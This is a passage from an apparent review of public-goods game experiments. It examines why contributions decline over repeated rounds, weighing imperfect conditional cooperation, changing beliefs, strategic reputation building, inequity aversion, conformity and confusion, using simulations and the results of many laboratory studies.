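Here the steady level is 0.956 / 0.575, or about 1.7 tokens. Each round, the group's distance from that level shrinks to *b* times what it was, so with a slope between 0 and 1 the group always approaches the steady level, whether it starts above or below. A group that started at 0 would climb to 1.7. Contributions fall in real experiments because people start at 8 to 10 tokens, far above the steady level of their own response rule.

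With perfect matching, the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1, so the formula gives no single steady level and any contribution level can persist. When the slope is just below 1, small differences in it greatly change the steady level, as the results for the Zurich intercept show.

| Slope | 0.425 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady level (of 20 tokens) | 1.7 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 9.6 | 19.1 |

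The average rule includes free riders. Excluding them raises the intercept and slope of the average table by about 30 per cent each, and the steady level from 1.7 to 2.8. Contributions in a group with no free riders would still fall by about two thirds.

Real participants don't have naive beliefs, and in the early rounds they contribute more than their contribution tables specify. Both facts slow the decline. The next table shows a group whose members all have the average contribution table, follow the two estimated equations and start with a belief of 10.

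| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 10.0 | 8.9 | 7.9 | 7.1 | 6.3 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Contribution | 7.4 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 |

The calculated contributions are close to the real ones, which fell from about 7.7 to 2.0. In this calculation, beliefs lose only about 11 per cent of their value per round, because people hold on to much of their old optimism. If the group played for long enough, its contributions would reach zero rather than stop at 1.7, because the estimated equations have a lower intercept than the average table.

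### Six simulated versions of the experiment

Fischbacher and Gächter did a similar calculation for all 140 participants. They replaced each person with a simulated player, started the players from the real contributions and beliefs of round 1, and regrouped them exactly as in the real sessions. They then varied the assumptions about how players contribute and form beliefs.

| How players contribute | How players form beliefs | What happens to contributions |
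|---|---|---|
| Perfect matching | Naive | Stay at 8 |
| Perfect matching | Estimated equation | Stay about level |
| Each person's own table | Naive | Fall much faster than in reality |
| Each person's own table and belief, weighted as estimated | Estimated equation | Follow the real decline closely |
| Same average table for everyone | Naive | Fall too fast, then level off |
| Same average table for everyone | Estimated equation | Second-best fit, but level off too early |

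Perfect matching with naive beliefs is the benchmark, in which nothing can lower contributions. Replacing the naive beliefs with the estimated equation tests whether people's expectations fall by themselves, and they hardly do. If one ignores the constant of 0.118 and multiplies by 0.984 nine times, contributions fall by 14 per cent over the game, which Fischbacher and Gächter give as the upper limit. With the constant included, the equation has a steady level of about 7.4, so a group that starts at 8 barely moves. Actual contributions fell by about 75 per cent, so changing beliefs carry the decline from one round to the next but do not start it.

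Contributions fall as soon as the simulated players use the real tables instead of matching perfectly. With naive beliefs they fall too quickly, because real people revise their beliefs only part of the way and at first contribute more than their tables specify. With the estimated equations, the simulated averages follow the real ones closely. A regression of real contributions on simulated ones has a slope of 1.002 and a constant of −0.036, where a perfect fit would give 1 and 0.

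The simulations that give everyone the same average table contain neither free riders nor perfect matchers, so they test whether differences between people matter. The result is nearly the same until the last few rounds. This is to be expected if everyone's response is roughly a straight line and the computer reshuffles the groups, because the average contribution in the next round then depends mainly on the average intercept and the average slope. Free riders matter because they lower those averages. Towards the end, the simulated contributions level off, as expected from an average table with a steady level of 1.7, while the real ones keep falling.

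### What the simulations can prove about causes

The simulations show that the measured behaviour is enough to produce the decline, but they don't rule out other causes. The wording in the abstract of Fischbacher and Gächter's December 2008 draft therefore fits the evidence better than the wording in the published abstract. They wrote in the draft that the decline "can be driven" by most people's preference to contribute less than others, but in the published version that it "is driven" by imperfect matching.

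The simulation's close fit is partly built in, because its two equations were estimated from the same ten rounds it reproduces, and an equation fitted to falling contributions will usually produce falling contributions. A tougher test would estimate the weights in some sessions and predict contributions in the others. The tables are independent of the live rounds, but they have a weight of only 0.242, and the simulation that relied on them without the estimated belief equation was far from the actual path of contributions.

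The simulations also assume that each table shows the participant's real preferences. If a participant wrote a rising table because she misread the payoffs, her simulated player would respond to falling contributions just as a conditional cooperator's would, and the decline would look like imperfect reciprocity. Confusion and reciprocity are also hard to tell apart in live play. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* points out that the others' contributions and a player's own earnings are often highly correlated, so a player who matches others and a player who learns from earnings can react alike.

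Still, the simulations show that, given the estimated equations, the decline requires neither free riders nor people growing more pessimistic than the facts warrant. To learn more, researchers have to intervene in the process or measure it in more detail.

### Cutting off the information

Neugebauer, Perote and colleagues (2009), in *Selfish-biased conditional cooperation*, hid the results from participants. If contributions fall because people see low contributions and then expect others to contribute less, people who see no results should keep contributing.

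In Bari, 36 people played ten rounds in fixed groups of three, with 50 units of money each and a marginal per capita return of 0.5. After every round, half learned what their partners had contributed and their own earnings. The other half learned nothing until the end. Everyone guessed their partners' total contribution each round and earned money for accuracy. The table gives the results as percentages of the 50 units.

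| | Results after every round | No results until the end |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution in round 1 | 35.2% | 39.2% |
| Average contribution over ten rounds | 24.4% | 41.4% |
| Belief in round 1 | 43.3% | 47.3% |
| Average belief over ten rounds | 32.6% | 51.0% |

Participants who saw the results lowered their contributions by about 2 percentage points of their money per round, and they also came to expect less from their partners. Among participants who did not see the results, neither contributions nor expectations declined detectably. In both conditions, people contributed about 8 to 10 points less than they expected from their partners, so they matched imperfectly throughout, but contributions fell detectably only when people could see the effects of this.

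The result is also evidence against the idea that people contribute strategically, at least when they are beginners. A player cannot encourage her partners to contribute if they will never learn what she did, so a strategic player in the no-results condition should contribute nothing. Participants in that condition contributed at least as much as the others from the start.

Neugebauer and colleagues also conclude that the decline does not come from errors that people correct with practice, which goes too far. The experiment shows that repeating the decision without feedback teaches people little. But the no-results condition hid people's earnings as well as their partners' contributions, so confused people who learn from their earnings would have kept contributing too. The sample was also small, with 18 people in each condition.

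The participants stayed too optimistic about what their partners would contribute, and the gap between beliefs and contributions didn't close over ten rounds, even for those who saw the results. In Zurich, beliefs were also higher than contributions in almost every round. Neugebauer and colleagues suspect that contributions would have fallen faster without this optimism, and the simulations with naive beliefs also suggest this.

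### Whether beliefs come before contributions

The contribution equation assumes that participants first form a belief about what others will contribute and then decide how much to contribute themselves. But a participant might instead decide to contribute 6 and then assume that others are much like her. Beliefs and contributions would then be correlated even if beliefs had no effect on contributions, and the weight of 0.666 on beliefs would be too high.

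Smith (2014), in *On the Dynamics of Contributions and Beliefs in Repeated Public Good Games*, examined this in a longer game, where 64 people played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four with 10 lab dollars each and a return of 0.5. An ordinary regression suggests that people contribute 0.77 more for each extra unit they expect from others. Smith then used only the part of each belief that could be predicted from the person's previous belief and the others' contributions in the previous round, because the person's current decision can't have influenced that part. The effect of beliefs dropped to 0.39. In the opposite direction, contributing one more unit raised a person's own belief by about 0.15.

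Smith also tested whether beliefs or contributions change first. Past beliefs didn't help to predict contributions, and a person's past contributions didn't help to predict her beliefs, so Smith concludes that the two decline together and that this challenges Fischbacher and Gächter's account. But in the same data, each extra unit that the other members contributed raised a person's belief in the next round by about half a unit, so beliefs do follow other people's contributions. Smith's tests cast doubt only on the claim that a person settles her belief before she chooses her own contribution. An effect of 0.39 is also still imperfect matching, and is further from full matching than 0.77.

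A trend that remains after the correction is harder to explain by matching alone. At a given belief, contributions in Smith's data fell by a further 0.06 lab dollars per round, or about 1.1 of the 10 over the whole game. *Comment on social preferences, beliefs, and the dynamics of free riding* (Smith, 2012) reanalyzes the Zurich data and finds that contributions also decline because people only partially match their own contributions from earlier rounds. People might be learning or losing their goodwill, and we can't tell which from either pattern.

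Newer theoretical work treats beliefs as changing rather than as a fixed starting point for decisions. *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* (Gavrilets, Tverskoi and colleagues, 2024) starts from a mathematical theory in which behaviour and beliefs change together under material, social and cognitive influences.

### Optimists and pessimists

Chaudhuri, Paichayontvijit and Smith (2017), in *Belief heterogeneity and contributions decay among conditional cooperators in public goods games*, found that some conditional cooperators start out optimistic about how much their group will contribute and others pessimistic. A pessimist who contributes 1 token because she expects others to contribute 1 looks like a selfish player. Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that these differences in beliefs, and the way people respond to them, can add to the decline caused by imperfect matching.

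Different expectations alone do not make contributions decline. Suppose four perfect matchers with naive beliefs start by contributing 16, 12, 8 and 4 tokens. In the next round each contributes the average of what the other three just gave, which is 8, 9.3, 10.7 and 12. The average is 10 in both rounds because the pessimists' increases exactly offset the optimists' cuts. A decline requires disappointed people to cut back by more than pleasantly surprised people add.

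Smith cites some evidence of that asymmetry from a study by Ashley, Ball and Eckel, in which people who had contributed more than their group's average reduced their contributions, while those who had contributed less stayed about where they were. If people generally respond this way, contributions should fall most in groups whose members contribute very different amounts. In Smith's 20-round game, each extra unit of standard deviation (a measure of spread) in a group's contributions was associated with an extra fall of 0.14 units in the group's average in the next round. In Fischbacher and Gächter's data, with the spread calculated across each session, the figure was 0.34, and in data from three other teams it was between 0.20 and 0.42.

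The direction of the link is consistent, but the spread predicts little of the round-to-round change in contributions. In Smith's data it accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation. In the Zurich data it accounts for at most 20 per cent, a figure that also includes the effects of changing beliefs and the round number. Part of the link may also be automatic, because when everybody contributes nothing, the spread is zero and the average can't fall further. Smith's regressions don't correct for how much the group was contributing to begin with.

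### Tables that change during play

All the Zurich simulations assume that a person's contribution table stays the same over the ten rounds and only her beliefs change. Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, tested this by asking subjects to fill in the whole table again in every round.

In Trento, 134 people played ten rounds of a two-person game, with a randomly drawn partner each round. Each player had 100 tokens and could send 0, 50 or 100 of them to the partner, who received three times the amount. The second player decided after the first. Before learning their role, participants stated what they would send as first player and how they would respond, as second player, to each of the three possible transfers. Perfect matching means sending back the same amount the first player sent.

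About two thirds of the participants started as conditional cooperators, and only 26 per cent of all participants kept the same strategy in every round. Andreozzi and colleagues called a participant stable if her round 1 strategy was also the one she used most often in rounds 6 to 10.

| Strategy in round 1 | Participants | Stable |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish (send nothing back) | 35 | 77.1% |
| Imperfect matching | 33 | 48.5% |
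| Perfect matching | 54 | 29.6% |
| Hump-shaped | 10 | 30.0% |

The most common change was from perfect matching to complete selfishness, and hardly anyone moved the other way. Pessimism about others explains some of this, since participants who expected generous responses were more likely to remain conditional cooperators. But even controlling for beliefs, a participant's odds of choosing a conditionally cooperative strategy fell by about 16 per cent with each round. In the steady-level formula, this means that the intercept and the slope both fell during the game, which lowered the steady level.

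Andreozzi and colleagues offer three explanations. Conditional cooperators may respond to what kind of people others are as well as to what they do, and stop cooperating when they discover that some would never return a favour. They may be selfish people who needed a few rounds to learn that returning money to a stranger doesn't pay. Or they may cooperate early because they could meet the same partners, or their partners' partners, again later in the session.

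The experiment tests the first explanation. Half of the participants, whenever they played first, saw the partner's complete strategy and so could tell whether the partner would have returned a favour. If the explanation were right, they should have stopped reciprocating sooner than the rest, but they didn't. Andreozzi and colleagues take this as a sign that learning the payoffs plays the larger role. That seems reasonable, but the experiment doesn't test learning directly and can't rule out strategic behaviour.

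The contrast with Zurich, where ten rounds of play left the tables unchanged, is harder to explain. The Zurich participants filled in only one table each, so they never saw what it earned them and had no chance to revise it. The Trento participants restated their strategy after each result, which may have made them think harder about it. Trento also used a different game, with two players and money that tripled. We won't know how much the tables change in the standard game until someone repeats the full 21-row table every round. The shift in Zurich towards the less generous table entries in later rounds suggests that willingness to match wasn't completely constant there either.

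### Selfish players who contribute early

In the accounts so far, people respond to what others have already contributed. Ambrus and Pathak (2010), in *Cooperation over finite horizons*, describe a forward-looking mechanism in which selfish players contribute early because doing so makes conditional cooperators contribute later.

In the standard game, an extra token pays off for its contributor if it leads the other members to contribute more than 1.5 additional tokens in total over the remaining rounds. They have nine rounds to respond to a token contributed in round 1, one round if it is contributed in round 9, and none if it is contributed in round 10, so a selfish player has less reason to contribute as the end approaches. As she contributes less, so do the conditional cooperators, and the whole group's contributions fall even though nobody is confused or surprised.

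Ambrus and Pathak prove this for a model in which everyone knows who is selfish and who reciprocates. Each reciprocator has a target contribution that rises with what the others have contributed so far and are contributing now. The proof needs several assumptions, and two are the most important. Reciprocators must respond at least a little to everyone's contributions, including those of players they know to be selfish, and one extra unit from the others must never raise the target by more than one unit. Under these assumptions, the game has only one subgame perfect equilibrium, except at a few special values of the return, and in it contributions never rise from one round to the next. Reciprocators also keep contributing for at least as long as any selfish player does.

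The experiments had 140 participants, recruited in the Boston area, who played the standard game in groups of four. In two of the sessions, participants played six games of ten rounds. After each game the computer usually reshuffled the groups, but a group had a 25 per cent chance of staying together for another game. Contributions by people who had already played four or more games still started well above zero and ended near it.

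Participants also expected the decline. In one session, 16 experienced participants forecast the others' contributions before a restarted game. On average they expected 10.9 tokens in the first round, 7.1 in the fifth and 2.2 in the tenth, and the others contributed 10.4, 4.8 and 1.6. Eleven of the 16 expected nothing in the last round, and all eleven contributed in the first. Under the belief equation from Zurich, participants would lower their expectations only after seeing low contributions.

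In other sessions, participants first played a gift game in which one person sent tokens and the other could return some. Ambrus and Pathak classified the eight people in each session who returned the smallest share as selfish and the eight who returned the largest share as reciprocal, and put them together in public-goods games. Selfish players stopped contributing earlier than reciprocal ones, as the model implies (after round 5.2 on average, compared with round 7.4). Selfish players also contributed more when the rest of their group was reciprocal (7.2 tokens) than when it was mostly selfish (4.8 tokens), which makes sense if they contribute to get others to contribute in return.

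The argument is weakest on the size of that response. In restarted games, players contributed 0.73 tokens more in round 2 for each extra token in the others' average contribution in round 1. One person's extra token raises that average by only a third, so her three group members together contribute about 0.73 tokens more, which returns 0.29 to her, about half of the 0.6 she gave up. Ambrus and Pathak acknowledge that this return alone is not enough and suppose that the effect continues into later rounds. They do not estimate the later effects, because by then everybody's contributions depend on everybody else's.

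The mechanism also cannot explain every decline. Contributions fall even under random regrouping, where an investment mostly benefits strangers, and the Bari participants whose partners could never learn of their contributions contributed anyway. Experience may explain part of the disagreement, since the Bari participants were new to the game, while Ambrus and Pathak's had often played 40 rounds or more.

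Experience may also change the shape of the decline. If imperfect matching causes the decline, contributions drop most early on, while the group is still far from its steady level. Selfish players who contribute to win the others' goodwill should instead keep contributing for a while and stop near the end. The table compares the calculation from the two Zurich equations with the restarted games of Ambrus and Pathak's most experienced participants, who had already played at least four games.

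| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation from the Zurich equations | 7.4 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Experienced players (16 people) | 10.9 | 11.8 | 11.4 | 10.3 | 8.6 | 5.9 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Experienced players who also made forecasts (20 people) | 10.1 | 8.7 | 8.6 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 4.5 | 2.3 |

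The 16 players in the middle row contributed about 11 tokens for four rounds and then dropped to zero, which looks strategic. The contributions of the 20 players who made forecasts declined more evenly. With four groups in one session and five in the other, the comparison is only suggestive. However, according to *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules*, contributions commonly drop to near zero as a known last round approaches. The Zurich equations also cannot produce the jump in contributions after a restart, because a player who has just seen nothing contributed would start the new game expecting low contributions. In Ambrus and Pathak's model, the jump occurs because a restart gives selfish players nine more rounds in which their contributions can influence the others.

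How much of the early contribution is strategic depends on how many people are selfish, and estimates differ. Chakraborty (2023) compared theories that combine reputation building with various unselfish motives, and estimated that 40 to 49 per cent of participants were selfish and 36 to 45 per cent wanted to maximise the group's total earnings. In the Zurich tables, only 23 per cent were free riders. Some of the difference could come from selfish people who cooperate strategically while they can still influence others, but that would not explain why they fill in a rising contribution table, since they play that game only once.

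## Experiments that change the payoffs: why people match, and why they fall short

Economists have proposed several motives that could lead people to contribute more when others do, but in the standard game most of these motives could produce the same rising contribution table. To tell them apart, researchers change what a token is worth, or where the others' contributions come from, and look at which tables change.

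### Motives that predict a flat table

Each token contributed to the project costs the contributor 0.6 and earns the other three members 1.2 in total. Suppose she is a plain altruist who values each token the others earn as much as *w* tokens of her own. Contributing is worth it to her if 1.2*w* is more than 0.6, so *w* must be above 0.5. This doesn't depend on what the others contribute, so she should write 20 in every row or 0 in every row. Someone who wants to maximize the group's total earnings has a *w* of 1 and writes 20 throughout.

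Other people may enjoy giving for its own sake, a motive that the economist James Andreoni called warm glow. If each further token gives them less pleasure, they stop when the next one gives less than the 0.6 it costs. They might stop at 5 tokens or at 12, but they give the same number in every row, because the others' contributions don't change the pleasure or the cost.

Fallucchi and colleagues point out an exception. Generous group members make a participant richer, and if money matters less to her as she gets richer, she will give up more of it for the same warm glow. The contributions in her table would then rise with those of the others, though probably by less than one for one. But the others' generosity is worth at most 24 tokens to her (£24 in their experiment), so the value she places on extra money would have to fall quickly as she gets richer.

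### Dislike of unequal payoffs

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that people dislike earning less than others and, usually to a smaller degree, dislike earning more. Economists call this inequity aversion. For a member of a group of four with payoff *x*, where the others earn *x*ⱼ, the utility is:

utility = *x* − (α/3) × Σ max(*x*ⱼ − *x*, 0) − (β/3) × Σ max(*x* − *x*ⱼ, 0)

The sums run over the three other members. α measures how much she minds being behind, and β how much she minds being ahead.

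Everyone receives the same amount from the project, so the gap between two members' payoffs equals the gap between their contributions. If the other three contribute 10 tokens each and she contributes nothing, she ends up 10 tokens ahead of each of them. The table shows her utility at two values of β.

| Own contribution | Payoff | Lead over each of the others | Utility if β = 0.4 | Utility if β = 0.8 |
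|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 10 | 28 | 24 |
| 5 | 29 | 5 | 27 | 25 |
| 10 | 26 | 0 | 26 | 26 |

Each token she contributes costs her 0.6 and reduces her lead by 1, which is worth β to her. If β is above 0.6, she contributes until she has matched the others, then stops because another token would cost her money and put her behind. If β is below 0.6, she contributes nothing. In general, matching is optimal if β is greater than 1 minus the marginal per capita return.

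In the standard game, inequity aversion therefore produces only perfect matchers and free riders, as long as the other three members contribute equal amounts. If they contribute 4, 8 and 12 tokens, a matcher gives 4. A fifth token would still reduce her lead over two people, but it would put her behind the third, so she would give it only if β were above 0.9 + α/2. Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions that β is below 1 and no greater than α rule this out. An inequity-averse matcher thus gives as much as the least generous of the others, which is usually less than the average.

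### Reciprocity and norms

A reciprocator repays kindness, so she may care about the others' earnings only to the extent that they have been generous to her. The weight *w* that she puts on their earnings then rises with their contributions. In the simplest version, she still doesn't match their contributions, but gives nothing while *w* is below 0.5 and everything once it is above.

People may also treat what the others do as a norm, and feel uncomfortable about falling below it. Fallucchi and colleagues use a model of this kind, based on work by Fehr and Schurtenberger. Someone who contributes *g* when the others contribute *G* on average loses ρ(*G* − *g*)² in utility if *g* is below *G*, and nothing otherwise. In the standard game her best contribution is:

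contribution = *G* − 0.3/ρ, or zero if that is negative

The discomfort grows with the square of the gap, so closing the last part of it relieves little discomfort, and she does not fully match. Unlike the simple versions of the other motives, this model allows imperfect matching even when the other group members all contribute the same amount.

### Removing the motives one at a time

Katuščák and Miklánek (2022), in *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, had 191 students in Prague fill in four contribution tables each. They played in groups of four with 10 tokens each and a return of 0.75. The payoffs were the same every time, but the number in each row of the table had a different origin:

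1. The group members' own choices, as in the usual design.
2. The choices of three people outside the group, which the experimenters assigned to the group members. The members had shown no kindness, so there was nothing to reciprocate, but a participant could still follow what other people had done.
3. Random numbers that a computer assigned to the group members as their contributions. These said nothing about how people behave, but they still determined who earned more.
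4. Random numbers unrelated to anybody's contribution. The members' actual contributions were also random, and the participant didn't see them.

In the last case, only misunderstanding or anchoring (a tendency to stay close to any number one has just seen) should make the contributions in a table rise. Katuščák and Miklánek call these residual factors. The slope in the table below is the average number of extra tokens participants contributed for each extra token in the row heading.

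| Origin of the number | Slope | Conditional cooperators | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group members' choices | 0.495 | 57.6% | 12.0% |
| Outsiders' choices | 0.492 | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| Computer, assigned to the members | 0.440 | 52.9% | 15.2% |
| Computer, unrelated to the members | 0.322 | 40.8% | 19.4% |

Removing reciprocity lowered the slope by 0.002, or 0.5 per cent of its original value. Removing conformity lowered it by a further 0.052 (about a tenth), and removing unequal payoffs by another 0.118 (about a quarter). The remaining 0.322, almost two thirds, was a response to meaningless numbers.

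Katuščák and Miklánek headlined the two-thirds figure in a 2020 draft, but lowered it to "at least 40 percent" in the published paper after a second experiment. In that experiment, separate groups saw the first and last versions, so nobody could carry habits over from one table to another. The residual share was 59 percent, and 45 percent among participants who understood the instructions well. Up to about half of the average response may therefore come from real motives.

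The near absence of reciprocity is surprising because researchers often describe conditional cooperation as reciprocity. The estimate has a standard error of 0.024, so reciprocity could still account for up to about a tenth of the slope. Reciprocity's share was 8.3 per cent among participants whose first table made them conditional cooperators, but that figure is probably too high. Some of those tables sloped upward by chance, so the same people's other tables would be flatter whatever their motives. The drop from the first version to the second also does not capture reciprocity in people who feel they should repay kindness to anyone, not just to those who were kind.

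In an earlier experiment, Bardsley and Sausgruber attributed two thirds of the response to reciprocity and one third to conformity. They showed participants contributions from their own group and from another group, and counted any response to the other group as conformity. Katuščák and Miklánek object that the members of a participant's own group had also seen the other group's contributions. If they still chose differently, the participant might assume they had a good reason and follow them, which is also conformity. Cappelletti, Güth and Ploner found a small role for reciprocity and about equal roles for anchoring and dislike of inequality. On balance, the evidence favours a small role for reciprocity, at least when each table shows only an average.

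The percentages are also based on the assumption that the effects of the motives add up. If a person who dislikes unequal payoffs responds more strongly when the others chose to be generous, there is no single correct way to divide the slope among the motives.

### Games in which matching can hurt everyone

Fallucchi and colleagues wanted to know whether people who match one for one understand what they are doing. In the standard game, matching always raises the group's earnings, so people who match without thinking fill in their tables the same way as people who have thought about it. At the University of East Anglia, 148 participants filled in tables for the standard game and for three others in which the tokens differed in value.

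In one of these games, a participant's tokens ranged in value from £1.15 down to 1p, in steps of 6p, if she kept them. Each token contributed to the project paid 40p to each of the four members. Seven tokens were worth less than 40p to keep, so even a selfish participant should contribute those seven. If she contributes only 3 because the others contribute 3, she earns 48p less than she would by contributing seven, and each of the others earns £1.60 less. In the two remaining games, the most profitable contribution for a selfish participant depended on what the others contributed. As they contributed more, it rose from 4 to 11 tokens in one game and fell from 9 to 4 in the other.

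In the standard game, 27 per cent of participants were strong matchers, but most of these did not match mechanically in the other games. There, they typically contributed the selfish amount when the others contributed less than about 7, and matched one for one above that. Only four of the 148 participants consistently made choices that hurt everybody in all three games, and two of those were strong matchers. The strong matchers also took no longer than the selfish participants to answer the control questions, about 115 seconds on average.

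This is good evidence that most strong matchers understand the payoffs. Fallucchi and colleagues also take it as evidence for a norm and against inequity aversion. Someone who minds being behind should contribute less than 7 when the others contribute 3, but the typical strong matcher didn't. To match one for one throughout, an inequity-averse person would need extreme values, such as an α of 4 and a β of 2.

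The argument counts against the explanation that matchers dislike earning less than others, but not against the explanation that they dislike only earning more. In the game where the selfish contribution is always 7, a person with an α of 0 and a β above 0.66 would contribute exactly as the typical strong matcher did. These values violate Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that α is at least as large as β, but they are close to the norm model, in which people are uncomfortable only when they contribute less than the others. The experiment gives clearer evidence that the discomfort is one-sided than it does about whether the discomfort concerns money or a norm.

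The weak matchers, 22 per cent of the participants, are harder to interpret. In two of the three new games, their tables did not differ detectably from those of selfish participants. The typical weak matcher contributed at most a few tokens more than the selfish amount. Only a ρ between 0.015 and 0.03 fits their behaviour across all four games, whereas matching requires a ρ of about 0.5 to 0.9, depending on the game.

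### The same person at different stakes

If people cooperate conditionally on principle, they should still do so when the cost changes. In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022) extended Gächter and colleagues' online experiment with eight sequential two-person games. If both players cooperate, each gets 500 points. If the first player cooperates and the second does not, the second gets 600 or 800 points and the first gets between 20 and 180.

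An inequity-averse second player returns cooperation if β is above the ratio of her gain from keeping the money to the payoff gap that keeping it creates. The table gives this threshold for each game, along with the share of conditional cooperators among the 106 online workers who finished the original experiment and the 143 Nottingham students who finished the new one.

| Second player's payoff from keeping | First player's payoff then | β needed to cooperate | Online workers | Students |
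|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 20 | 0.17 | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| 600 | 40 | 0.18 | 48.1% | 48.3% |
| 600 | 90 | 0.20 | 35.8% | 37.8% |
| 600 | 180 | 0.24 | 44.3% | 36.4% |
| 800 | 20 | 0.38 | 38.7% | 32.9% |
| 800 | 40 | 0.39 | 34.9% | 38.5% |
| 800 | 90 | 0.42 | 33.0% | 28.0% |
| 800 | 180 | 0.48 | 27.4% | 32.2% |

Averaged over the four games in each half of the table, the share falls from about 42 to 33 per cent in both samples as the threshold rises. Selfish people who sometimes make mistakes would produce the same pattern, because they make fewer mistakes when mistakes cost more.

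Baader and colleagues therefore ran a laboratory experiment in which 97 students each made 64 decisions as second player, from which the researchers could estimate a β and an error rate for 70 of the students. The average β was 0.41, and 64 of the 70 had values significantly above zero, so most of them did care about the other player's earnings. A model of selfishness plus error predicted 80 per cent of the 70 students' choices, and adding β raised this to 89 per cent.

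Baader and colleagues also used these data to test for reciprocity. The first player gives up a safe payoff by cooperating, and a reciprocator should care more about someone who gave up more. They could test this for 68 people and found a significant difference for only four, fewer than the seven or so expected by chance at their 10 per cent threshold. But the test covers only rewards for kindness, and earlier research suggests that people respond more strongly to unkindness. In the published version, Baader and colleagues (2024) conclude that conditional cooperation is "not a fixed trait" but a result of people's concern for others and the incentives they face.

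Two earlier studies found similar average values of β, 0.47 and 0.48. If β follows a bell curve with the spread these three studies report, between a fifth and a third of people have a β above 0.6 and should match in the standard game. That is close to the 27 per cent of strong matchers at East Anglia. However, in one of the earlier studies, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann also had their participants play a public-goods game. The measured values of β predicted the behaviour of the whole group much better than that of individuals.

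### Doubling the benefit in a one-time game

Under inequity aversion, doubling the return from 0.4 to 0.8 lowers the β needed for matching from 0.6 to 0.2, so by the same rough calculation about four fifths of people should match. If they expect others to contribute about 45 per cent, average contributions should rise by around 20 percentage points even without a change in those expectations. Altruism and warm glow also predict an increase, since a token now costs its contributor 0.2 instead of 0.6.

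Struwe and colleagues found no such increase. In their main experiment, 716 British adults and Austrian students each made a single decision in a group of four, with a return of either 0.4 or 0.8. When everyone had 100 units of money, contributions were 0.7 points lower at 0.8 than at 0.4 (95 per cent confidence interval −6.4 to 5.0). In a further condition the researchers halved the money to 50 units, so that full cooperation was worth no more than before, and contributions were 4.7 points higher (−0.9 to 10.3). Expectations didn't change detectably either. The return also didn't matter in a second experiment, in which 640 people contributed to a project that also benefited people who could not contribute.

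For each extra unit that people expected from the others, they contributed between 0.63 and 1.03 units more, depending on the sample. This relationship was about the same at both rates of return. People seem to have followed what they thought others would do without much regard to the cost, which fits conformity better than any motive that involves weighing costs against benefits.

These results seem to contradict the Nottingham ones. One likely reason is that the Nottingham participants saw many games and could compare the payoffs, whereas Struwe and colleagues' participants saw only one return. This can't be the whole explanation, because Struwe and colleagues cite two studies of one-time prisoner's dilemmas in which cooperation rose strongly with its benefits. The stakes may be easier to see in a prisoner's dilemma, which has only two options, than in a choice among 101 possible contributions.

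### Why people stop short

Because every token costs the same, a participant will stop partway only if the next token is worth less to her than the last one. Plain altruism and simple reciprocity don't make later tokens worth less, so both lead to contributing all or nothing. Inequity aversion makes them worth less only at the point where her contribution equals another member's, which can explain a shortfall if the others contribute different amounts. But the shortfall in the tables is largest when the others contribute 20 on average, and then they must all be contributing about 20, so there is no less generous member to match.

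The norm model allows a shortfall in every row, but it gets the pattern wrong. At a ρ of 0.03, the formula gives a constant shortfall of 10 tokens. Such a person would contribute nothing until the others averaged more than 10, and would then add a full token for each one-token rise in their average. Real weak matchers typically contribute about half of what the others do at every level. Dividing the discomfort by *G* would make the shortfall proportional, but Fallucchi and colleagues did not estimate this version.

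None of the four studies explains the size of the shortfall. Katuščák and Miklánek split the slope of the tables into parts but did not analyze the gap between that slope and 1. In the two-person games, people could only cooperate or not, so nobody could match partly. In Struwe and colleagues' one-time games there was hardly any shortfall, because people contributed on average about as much as they expected from the others.

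Inferring a motive from a participant's table also requires that the participant understood the payoffs. The evidence of understanding is strongest for strong matchers, and contributions would not fall in a group made up only of them. The evidence is much weaker for partial matchers, whose shortfall the imperfect-matching account relies on to explain the decline. Some partial matchers may care a little about the others, and some may be selfish people who wrote down rising numbers because the numbers in the rows were rising. If Katuščák and Miklánek's subtraction is right, real motives account for only 0.17 of the 0.495 tokens by which the average entry rose, and the true shortfall is much larger than the tables suggest.

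## Experiments on confusion: misunderstanding and learning as rival explanations

If some partial matchers are selfish people who misread the payoffs, the same may be true of other contributors, and learning could then explain the decline. The confused-learner account makes this argument in four steps:

1. Most participants want to earn as much money as they can.
2. Many of them don't see that contributing nothing always earns them the most, so they begin with a middling amount.
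3. They see their earnings after each round. Every token they contribute costs them 0.6 of a token, and they gradually notice that contributing less pays more.
4. Average contributions therefore fall, although nobody is disappointed in anybody else.

Each of these claims could be true without the others. People could misread the payoffs and still care about the other group members, or they could be selfish and confused but base their choices on the other members' contributions instead of their own earnings.

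### The restart effect

Andreoni's 1988 comparison of fixed groups and random regrouping also raised an early problem for the learning account. After ten rounds, he restarted the game without warning, and contributions jumped back up, more in fixed groups than among regrouped participants. Someone who has learned over ten rounds that contributing loses money should still know it in round 11. Many researchers therefore took this restart effect as evidence that learning doesn't cause the decline.

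Burton-Chellew (2022), in *The restart effect in social dilemmas shows humans are self-interested not altruistic*, replicated the jump in contributions after a restart. The jump disappeared when group members couldn't see one another's contributions and so couldn't influence one another. It still occurred when participants knowingly played with computers programmed to replicate human decisions. Burton-Chellew concludes that self-interest and irrational beliefs about the payoffs can explain the restart effect without altruism.

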